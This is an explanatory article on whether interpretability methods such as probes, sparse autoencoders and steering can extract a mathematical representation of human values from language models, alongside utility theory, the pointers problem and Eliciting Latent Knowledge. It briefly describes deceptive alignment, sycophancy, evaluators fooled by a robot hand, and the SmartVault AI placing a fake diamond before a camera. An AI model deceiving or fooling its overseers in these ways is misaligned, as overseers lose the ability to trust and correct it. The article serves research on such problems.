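# Extracting a mathematical representation of human values from a trained AI model

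## Background: neural networks, interpretability and the idea of reading values out of a model

Extracting human values from a trained AI model is a proposed line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with what people value. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting how pieces of human writing continue. A model will predict the rest of an apology, a eulogy or a court judgment better if it has learned something about what people praise and condemn, so a model that predicts well may contain a detailed representation of human values in its internal numbers. Supporters of the proposal want to find that representation, express it mathematically and use it as a starting point for alignment research. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from language models, and the more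 ambitious uses concern future systems that would be much more capable.

### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, set by training rather than by hand. During training, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next piece with the piece that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual piece slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers therefore do not deliberately write in what a model learns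 about people, and nobody has a list of what it has learned.

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). The layers adjust each token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of two meanings, the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text. An activation is the list of numbers that the network produces at one layer while it processes an input. Activations differ with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training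 ends.

Modern language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's initial vector. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so that after layer *L* the stream is a plain sum:

*h*_L = *h*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*_L

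Here *h*₀ is the initial vector and each *u* is what one layer added. The stream does no processing of its own. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. If the stream represents a concept like honesty, it is natural to look for a direction, which is a particular mixture of many coordinates.

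### What interpretability looks for

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's mechanisms when they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical aim. Researchers can break a network into parts and work out what each one does, or they can start with a human concept and look for what corresponds to it in the network. The second approach is easier, but it finds only what someone could already define and label. This limits its use for values, which researchers look for inside a model largely because they are hard to define.

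Reading values out of a model is a special case of what Sharkey and colleagues call microscope AI, which means training a network on more data than people could take in and then studying the network to learn what it found. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) describes a project of this kind in chess, which searched DeepMind's program AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked, in order to teach them to grandmasters. Chess games have winners, so researchers can check whether a concept helps people play better. They would have no comparable check for a value extracted from a model.

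Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where *h* is the activation and each *c* is the vector for one concept. The length of each vector represents the concept's intensity, so a vicious remark would contribute a longer rudeness vector than a mildly rude one, in the same direction.

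The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work like this, is false. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object that nothing could refute the weak version, that some concepts work like this, because a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". They want every claim to name the model, the place in the model, the exact feature and the test data. A feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear formula predicts it from the activations with an average error below a stated tolerance. Under this requirement, "Language models have an honesty direction" would have to become something like "At layer 15 of this model, a linear formula picks out the honest statements in this dataset 95% of the time".

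Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being readable from the activations and the network using that feature to produce its output, which researchers often conflate. For example, a model might contain a perfectly readable record of what people condemn that has no effect on what it writes.

### Four tools and a small example

In a simplified example, a network whose activations have only two numbers processes four short texts. In the first, a witness tells the truth in court to her own disadvantage, and the activation is (4, 3). In the second, a son admits to his parents that he crashed the car, and the activation is (6, 1). The other two texts have the same settings but don't involve honesty. The activation is (1, 2) when a court adjourns for lunch and (3, 0) when a family sits down to dinner.

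A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving a score *w* · *h* + *b*. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. With *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −3.5, the two honest texts score 0.5 and 2.5 and the other two −2.5 and −0.5, so a positive score means "honest" and the probe makes no mistakes on these four texts. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe can learn something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. For example, if every honest text had come from a courtroom, this probe might have learned to detect courtroom texts instead of honest ones.

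The difference-in-means method needs no training. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes it as averaging the activations for texts with the trait and subtracting the average for texts without it. When the trait is a value, the result is a value direction. The honest texts average (5, 2) and the others (2, 1), so the direction is (3, 1). Measured along this direction, the honest texts score 15 and 19 and the others 5 and 9, so a cut-off at 12 also sorts them perfectly. The two methods can still disagree on a new text. A fifth text with the activation (3, 4) scores 13 here and is classed as honest, but the probe gives it −0.5 and classes it as not honest. The original four texts are not enough to determine which is right. A real activation space has thousands of dimensions, so many more directions can fit the same examples but disagree on new ones.

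Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features without being given a concept to look for. They rely on the idea of superposition, that a network can store more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network with two halves. The first turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activation by adding up the matching directions from a learned dictionary, each scaled by its strength. Training typically minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. For the toy network, the dictionary needs only three directions: honesty (3, 1), courtroom (1, 2) and family (3, 0). The truthful witness, at (4, 3), is one part honesty plus one part courtroom. One could also build (4, 3) from 1.5 parts courtroom and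 0.83 parts family, but those strengths add up to 2.33 instead of 2, so the penalty favours the first combination. This preference for few features and low strengths replaces the labels used to train a probe. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them. Real dictionaries are vast (one for GPT-4 had 16 million entries), and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, remark that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

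Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, one replaces *h* with *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction and α sets the size of the change. In the example, adding the honesty direction (3, 1) once to the activation for the court that adjourns for lunch, (1, 2), gives (4, 3), the same activation as the truthful witness. If the model's writing then turns towards honesty, the direction has some causal influence on its output, which a probe could not have shown. A large α is less informative. At α = 10 the activation becomes (31, 12), far from any other in the example, and odd behaviour there reveals little about the model's normal operation. Some directions steer better than others, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, look for the reason in a feature's connections to later parts of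 the network.

The ideas behind these tools are older than the present models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in a network's word vectors "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). After OpenAI's GPT-2 continued a prompt about Legolas and Gimli in passable Tolkien style, the Future of Life Institute relayed a remark by the researcher Kaj Sotala that the system had constructed a representation simply by trying to carry out its task. The present proposal grew out of that idea. Interest in directions then grew quickly, and Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)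 describes a newer kind of tool, which turns an activation directly into English sentences, some of which are false.

### Why anyone wants values in formal terms

Rules written to give a machine human values leave things out. People can recognise a cat in a photograph without being able to explain how, and they can tell kindness from condescension far more reliably than they can define either. A care robot ordered to prevent falls could comply by never letting anyone stand up. Adding a rule against this would fix that case but leave others uncovered.

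Developers therefore rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. This captures much that nobody could have written as a rule. But raters can reward only what they notice, and those who can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct will rate both the same. They may rate flattery even higher, which is one route to sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they already believe. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, adds that this kind of training gives little insight into whether a model has adopted the desired values or only learned to imitate them.

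A formal account of human values would give researchers something to inspect, dispute and test on cases that no rater saw. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" as a substitute, which risks reducing complicated cultural concepts to a choice between A and B. Kim separates the technical question of how to encode values from the normative question of which values to encode. Extraction mainly addresses the technical question. A faithful record of what people value would include their cruelty and prejudices, and someone would still have to decide what to do about those.

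Alignment researchers also distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue it. Suppose developers had a flawless measure of honesty and trained a model on it. The model could still turn out honest only in situations that resemble its training, or it could behave well during training while concealing other objectives. Naseem lists the second possibility, called deceptive alignment, among the main alignment challenges. An extracted representation of values would primarily help with outer alignment, by showing developers what goal to choose, but it would not ensure that a system pursues that goal.

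### The argument in five premises

According to the proposal, interpretability can supply a formal account of human values good enough for alignment research to build on. This conclusion depends on five premises, each of which would weaken the proposal in a different way if it were false.

1. Trained models contain a representation of human values. Besides the point about prediction, *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a reason from psychology: human values sit largely in the verbal part of a person's own world model (the learned knowledge with which a mind represents and predicts the world), and culture does much to shape that part. If so, a network that learns from a culture's writing is learning from the right material. But a model's concepts need not line up with human ones. Kim compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a slow-growing affection somewhere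 between liking and love, to someone who knows nothing of Korean culture. The evidence is in "Whether a trained model forms a concept of human values".

2. Researchers can locate the representation and tell it apart from similar things. A model may also represent moral vocabulary, the opinions of particular groups and the answers that raters like, and it has behavioural tendencies of its own. A direction that fits a set of labelled texts could belong to any of these. "Different things inside a model that could be taken for human values" separates the candidates, and "Value directions found inside language models" covers the experiments.

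3. Researchers can give it mathematical form. A direction is already a mathematical object, but it only ranks texts as more or less honest. It contains no answer to the question of how much honesty to give up for how much kindness. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers, would contain one, provided that human values are orderly enough to have such a function. The options are in "What a mathematical representation of values could be", and the attempts to recover one in "Utility and reward functions recovered from language models".

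4. The mathematical object can cover how values change. A faithful extraction from the writing of a slaveholding society might well have endorsed slavery. Some proposals therefore aim at the values people would arrive at after reflection, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does, and it is far from obvious that a model of what people have written contains those. "Value trajectories: representing how values change" takes this up.

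5. The result is usable. People might use it to check another system's plans, or as that system's goal, which is roughly what the plan known as Retarget the Search would do with it. "Using an extracted representation: as a goal, a check or a starting point" compares these uses. They differ in how much error they tolerate, and present tools make plenty, so the premise also depends on "How accurate and robust the extraction would have to be".

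## What a mathematical representation of values could be

The simplest mathematical representation of someone's values could be a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) gives each value its own ordering. For honesty, *e* ≼ *e*′ means that *e*′ is at least as honest as *e*. People find orderings easy to supply because they only have to compare things. Suppose a man with dementia asks his nurse when his late wife will visit. The nurse thinks it best to tell him the truth gently, second best to change the subject and worst to lie. Her ordering doesn't show how much worse each answer is than the one ranked above it.

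The missing information matters once outcomes are uncertain. If the nurse tries to tell the truth, she may be equally likely to do it gently or to lose her nerve and lie. An agent that follows a utility function picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. With utilities of 10 for the gentle truth, 4 for changing the subject and 0 for lying, the attempt averages 5, so she should try to tell the truth. If changing the subject has a utility of 6 instead, she should change the subject, although the ordering of the three outcomes is the same.

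The numbers are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, *U*′ = *aU* + *b* with *a* > 0, changes no decision, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer. If 10, 4 and 0 become 120, 60 and 20, the attempt averages 70 and still beats changing the subject. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. This makes it hard to add two people's utilities together, because neither function shows how many of the nurse's units equal one of her patient's. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers whether to weight each person's utilities by their intensity and add them up. One objection he raises is that many preferences are about how other people live, such as a wish to spread one's religion.

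A person has a utility function only if their choices are consistent enough. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between two pairs of gambles in a way no utility function can reproduce. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

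A reward function scores single steps. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the agent tries to maximise a total that usually gives later rewards less weight:

*G* = *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Reward functions transfer well to new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that they usually describe a task more briefly and robustly than a list of what to do in each state. But many values concern patterns over time. A visit on Friday is worth more if the visitor promised on Monday to come, and a score for Friday's step can't reflect that unless the description of Friday's state includes the promise. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the problem by scoring whole sequences of states and actions, which makes step-by-step reward a special case.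 (Reward functions that themselves change come up in "Value trajectories: representing how values change".)

### Distances and taxonomies

A geometry of values treats each value as a point or a direction and records how close the values are to one another, as psychologists do with Schwartz's circle of values. In the toy network from the previous section, the honesty direction was (3, 1). If kindness were (1, 3), the cosine of the angle between them would be 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. This number depends on the units, so doubling the second coordinate of both directions raises it to 0.68. The angles stay the same if every direction is reversed, so someone who hated both honesty and kindness would have the same angles as someone who loved both. A geometry can therefore show that two values are related, but not whether either is good. Like a single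 direction, it also can't settle trade-offs.

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) starts from social psychology and represents a value as a taxonomy *V* = (*N*, *E*, *I*). *N* is a set of concepts, *E* links general concepts to more specific ones, and *I* gives each concept an importance, which ranges from −1 (opposition) to 1 in the paper's examples. For example, "fairness" might be at the top, with "reciprocity" below it. The concepts at the bottom are properties, which are conditions that a computer can check. A parent concept's importance must be some kind of average of its children's.

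The running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who kept asking for help and never offered any. Volunteers who supported older people took it to mean dividing the work evenly among themselves, since the older members were free to ask for help without giving any back. In the taxonomy, both communities can share the same concepts but assign them different importance. The volunteers assign an importance of 0 to the two give-and-take properties and 0.9 to the even division of work.

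Osman and d'Inverno score a community's behaviour by multiplying how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. If two properties have importances of 1 and 0.5, and the community satisfies them to degrees of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance, a community that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75. An average also lets success on one property make up for failure on another, so a limit that nobody may cross would need a different rule. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of rule open.

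People can read and dispute such a structure. According to the longer version of the model, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), three doctors at a Barcelona hospital agreed that justice came first, then avoiding harm, then patients' autonomy, then beneficence. But engineers have to write the properties, and they can easily get them wrong. The give-and-take property is described as nobody asking for more help than they offer, but the published formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. A member who asked for help ten times and offered it twice has a ratio of 5 and passes, while one who did the reverse has a ratio of 0.2 and fails. An AI system that optimised this formula would favour members who ask for more than they offer, whom the single mothers wanted to keep out.

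*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps Osman and d'Inverno's concept of a value but learns the scoring function from preferences and behaviour. The hypothesis is that the function can reproduce the results of people's moral reasoning accurately enough, even if it does not match how they reason.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

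Armstrong builds a utility function out of partial preferences. A partial preference is a person's comparison, within their own mental model, of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, or walking down an alley with or without being mugged. Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels it. To collect them, Armstrong suggests asking about imagined situations, in questions short enough not to change the person's mind.

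A program then combines the preferences. It groups similar ones, extends each group to situations the person never considered, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up by weight. Preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", then raise or lower the weights. If the nurse gives frankness a weight of 2 and gentleness 3, a gentle evasion beats a harsh truth by 3 to 2. If she also wishes she were braver about the truth, and the program doubles the weight of frankness, the harsh truth wins by 4 to 3. Whoever designs the procedure chooses how far such a wish should shift the weights. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. People supply the assumptions, and the AI does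 most of the inferring.

Armstrong knows that human preferences are far from a utility function, but he aims for one because he expects utility functions to stay more stable than other kinds of preference when an AI modifies itself. He says the procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one, and he hopes the many arbitrary choices involved won't matter much as long as all of them avoid disasters.

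The step from partial preferences to full ones is the most doubtful. Someone may value happy experiences but have no idea which physical systems, other than people and animals, have experiences. A rule that covers every possible world would have to cover those systems too. Armstrong assigns this problem to an earlier stage of the plan, which must work out what the person's concepts refer to.

### The pointers problem

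That earlier stage is a difficulty for every function described so far, because each needs an input. The things people value, such as friends, promises and forests, are variables in their own model of the world. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, calls these variables latent because people infer them from what they see and hear. The physical state of the world is the obvious candidate for the input, but hardly anybody cares about particular arrangements of molecules, and people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

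People also care about how things really are, not just about their own estimates. A mother wants her son abroad to be happy, not just to sound happy on the phone. In Wentworth's model, a person chooses the actions that maximise the expected value of *U*(*X*), where *X* stands for the latent variables in the person's model of the world and the expectation comes from the person's own beliefs. A helpful AI should raise *U*(*X*) itself, but *X* may not correspond to anything outside the person's model. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's model corresponds to *X*. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, nothing corresponds to it. Trees are easier because they form a repeating pattern and studying one helps to predict others, so an alien with very different concepts could still recognise them. Most moral concepts probably fall between these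 two cases.

Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in an obscure country, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world with a genocide low only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, because otherwise they don't notice the killings. The AI learns that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead would not help much, because they can't foresee most of the consequences and may lack the concepts to understand them, just as premodern people would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

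Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour would not be enough to determine what they value. It depends on their estimates, so it can't show how they would judge the cases they are wrong about. It also can't show how much they care about people their choices will never affect. If an AI reasons with the person's model of the world, it adopts their mistakes, but if it reasons with a better model, the inputs to their utility function may not exist in that model.

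A value direction from a language model has a related weakness. Its input is an activation produced by a text, so it scores descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If a well-written account of a lie produces the same activation as an account of an honest statement, both get the same score. The pointers problem does become easier if a language model already has variables close to the human ones, but someone would still have to connect those variables to the world.

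### Inferring beliefs and values together

In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they approved because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré argue that such feedback should be interpreted as approval of what the evaluator believed had happened. Someone who didn't know the evaluator's beliefs could just as easily conclude that she wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

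They describe both the behaviour and her beliefs about it as lists of feature strengths. For a sequence of events ξ, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present. For an observation *o*, ε(*o*) lists how strongly the person believes it to be present. Her values are a list *R* with one number per feature. Then:

true score: *G*(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)*R*₁ + λ₂(ξ)*R*₂ + …

her feedback: *G*_O(*o*) = ε₁(*o*)*R*₁ + ε₂(*o*)*R*₂ + …

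In one of their examples a child called Alice rates four stories, and she notices everything that is in them.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that non-linear telling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons −1. Story 1 then implies −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 implies 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how she would rate any story, if these are the only features she cares about and her rating is the sum of their values.

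The next example uses the same arithmetic for a person who checks computer code. The features are now security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code has a vulnerability, but she misses it and believes none of them has one. Her ratings are therefore compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, and an AI could infer that she likes them and write insecure code. Someone who wrongly assumed that she had noticed the vulnerability would also get her values wrong. They would conclude from the same ratings that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities, because the flawed code got exactly the rating that valid code without one would get.

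Lang and Forré write the remaining ambiguity as Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*), where *V* is the set of possible value lists, ker *E* contains the lists that would produce a rating of zero for everything she saw, and Λ converts a list into true scores. Adding a list from ker *E* to her real values changes none of her ratings but may change what an AI should do. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the examples are varied enough. In the code example, adding one piece in which she spots a vulnerability is enough, even though she still misreads the old one. But this works only if someone already knows what she believed about each piece, and that knowledge can be circular. If we describe a person with a single feature called "goodness", knowing how much of it each event contains amounts to knowing her values.

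Lang and Forré's suggestion for real people resembles the extraction proposal. It replaces the human features with an AI's internal representations, which works if a linear map can turn those representations into the human features. Sparse autoencoders give some reason to hope that such a map exists. A second version of the AI would imitate the person's mistaken beliefs. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable training checkpoint. Researchers would train a linear probe to predict the person's ratings from this version's activations, then apply the probe to the full model's activations. Lang and Forré call imitating the person's beliefs the most speculative part, and they report no experiments. Their theory also assumes that values are linear in the features, so it can't represent the values of someone who thinks a frank remark is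 good only if it is also kind, unless "frank and kind" is itself a feature.

### What behaviour leaves open

Habit, weakness and bias, as well as mistaken beliefs, lead people to make choices that don't match their values. Armstrong and Mindermann represent all of these with a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward function *R* and produces behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. In their setup, even an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation learns only that *p* and *R* together produce π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π is enough to prove it.

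Consider a woman who picks tea over coffee nine times in ten. A common assumption is that people choose by a logistic rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and β is how sensitive her choices are to that difference. Odds of nine to one mean that βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 1, Δ is 2.2 and she prefers tea. If her planner is twice as sensitive, Δ is 1.1. If her planner is perverse, with β = −1, Δ is −2.2, so she prefers coffee but usually chooses tea. Watching her choose another ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of βΔ, but it wouldn't show which of these cases is true.

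The difference between 2.2 and 1.1 is mostly harmless because it only rescales her rewards, but it would matter if someone had to weigh her wishes against her husband's. With −2.2, an AI trying to please her would have to bring coffee. A more ordinary possibility is that tea is at the front of the cupboard and she tends to take whatever is in front. If that habit alone accounts for the 2.2, she has no preference between tea and coffee. Moving the coffee to the front would test for this one habit, but by the theorem, whatever her real preference is, some planner would also fit her behaviour after the move.

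Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't distinguish their values from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any planner and reward function *R* that fit the behaviour, they build an opposite pair with the reward function −*R* and a planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

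Some absurd explanations of the woman's behavior are also among the simplest. She might be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does at every moment, or she might want nothing and act purely on reflex. A realistic explanation needs far more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are about as short as any can be in programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic ones are longer. This matters because an AI that has no information about the reward function can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. For any policy it adopts, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

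People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An AI would need such assumptions too.

### Whether looking inside helps

The theorem is about behaviour, while interpretability offers evidence about what happens inside a system. Suppose researchers could look into the tea drinker's brain and found that her choice depends on the sum of two variables, one that is higher for tea than for coffee and another that tracks what is at the front of the cupboard. They could then separate her habit of taking what is at the front from the rest of what drives her choice, without rearranging the cupboard to see what she chooses.

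The sign of the first variable would still be ambiguous. It could measure how much she wants each drink, with her brain picking the one she wants more, or how much she dislikes each drink, with her brain picking the one she dislikes more. The circuit is the same in both cases, and no part of it is labelled "reward". Most people would settle the question by looking at what else the variable is connected to, such as pleasure when she drinks tea or disappointment when it runs out. This is sensible, but it assumes that pleasure and disappointment are signs of what someone wants. Armstrong accepts the same kind of assumption in his own plan. Partial preferences are part of a person's mental model, so a theorem about behaviour doesn't rule them out, but counting them as the person's preferences is still an assumption. Seeing the internals removes some of the ambiguity, but leaves open which internal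 variables should count as values.

Researchers can see a language model's internals, but not those of the people whose values they want. The text the model learned from has an advantage over records of behaviour because it includes people's judgments of each other. A sentence like "She only drinks tea because her mother did" separates a habit from a preference. A model that predicts such sentences well has probably learned something about the assumptions people share, and extraction might recover these too. But people's judgments differ, so researchers would still have to choose whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgments of their own values shifted with the order of the questions.

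### The case for a fully formal goal

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), from the non-profit alignment research group Orthogonal, proposes giving an AI a goal that consists entirely of mathematics, with no human concepts for the AI to interpret. carado rejects goals that refer to concepts inside the AI because those concepts break and reform as the AI learns and improves itself, so such a goal may lose or change its meaning just when the AI becomes powerful. A mathematical goal passes carado's test if an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. Designers would then build an AI of limited power that pursues the same goal well enough. carado expects goals that point into the AI's model to work only up to a certain point, whereas a mathematical goal should remain good however capable the AI becomes.

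If this is right, it is a serious problem for extraction. The numbers in a value direction have meaning only in the network they came from, and retraining that network could make them useless.

The usual objection is that morality may have no mathematical form. A firefighter deciding whom to carry out of a burning house doesn't work from an equation, and a person's moral sense may consist of recognising fuzzy patterns that no simple formula reproduces. Someone who wouldn't trust a formula to run their own life has little reason to let an AI follow one. This objection is good against short formulas and weaker against long ones, since a neural network that recognises fuzzy patterns is itself a mathematical function with billions of parameters. But such a function would not satisfy carado if its inputs were again the concepts of some AI.

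Orthogonal's own candidate, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), roughly defines the goal by what a particular person would have answered, after long hypothetical deliberation, if asked a different question. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson formalized it mathematically in a post by carado. The definition can stay fairly compact because it relies on the person's moral judgment instead of trying to write morality down. It still has to pick out that person's question and answer within a mathematical description of the whole universe. This is another pointers problem, although a stored file is probably easier to point to than happiness.

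## Different things inside a model that could be taken for human values

Imagine a probe that sorts a thousand short stories into admirable and shameful ones without a mistake. It must be using something in the model's activations, but that need not be a representation of human values. At least four things could sort most stories the same way:

- The model's own preferences are whatever leads it to choose one action over another when it acts.
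- Its knowledge of what people value is the part of its world model that represents what matters to people, whether or not they would think of it in a particular case.
- Predicted approval is its estimate of what people would say about something, or how they would rate it.
- The author average is the mixture of attitudes in its training text, where people who wrote more count for more.

Drowning a stranger for his watch comes out badly on all four. A popular policy with a hidden cost can separate them. Suppose a town switches to a cheaper water source, which saves every household £10 a month. The new water is slightly corrosive and dissolves some lead from the old pipes. Over the years this will harm some children's learning, but so gradually that hardly anyone will connect it with the water. A model that has learned enough chemistry could work this out from a description of the water and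 the pipes. On a scale from −10 to 10, the scores might look like this:

| What the extractor has found | Score for the switch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people value | −8 | Parents care far more about their children's health than about £10 a month |
| Predicted approval | 6 | Residents would notice only the lower bills |
| Author average | 3.4 | Most people who write about cheaper water welcome it, and a few engineers warn about pipes |
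| The model's own preferences | 9 | Its developers rewarded it for cutting costs |

The 3.4 is a weighted average, assuming that 70% of the relevant text comes from people who would score the switch at 6, 20% from people who would score it at 0 and 10% from people who would score it at −8.

"What people value" is ambiguous. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, treats people's preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets for alignment. The residents prefer the switch, but it is against their interests. The −8 is based on the assumption that an extractor should give priority to what the residents care about most. Someone has to make that choice before the search begins.

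A model also doesn't normally write like the average author. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, so if a letter begins like a toxicologist's, the model should give it a toxicologist's conclusion. An average in the extracted representation may instead come from the researchers' method, since difference-in-means averages activations over many texts by many people.

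Marks and colleagues think later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to. If so, preferences that seem to be the model's own may be the Assistant's, and the same network could act on different preferences while playing another character. The Utility Engineering experiments study such preferences by fitting a utility function to a model's choices (see "Utility and reward functions recovered from language models"). Even a function that fit perfectly would describe the model rather than the people it learned from.

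### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine the gap between what a model represents and what a person would approve of in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates many devices to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them may end with a fake diamond in front of the camera, so that the video looks fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the fake somewhere in its computation.

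Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious method is to train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. They describe two reporters this training could produce.

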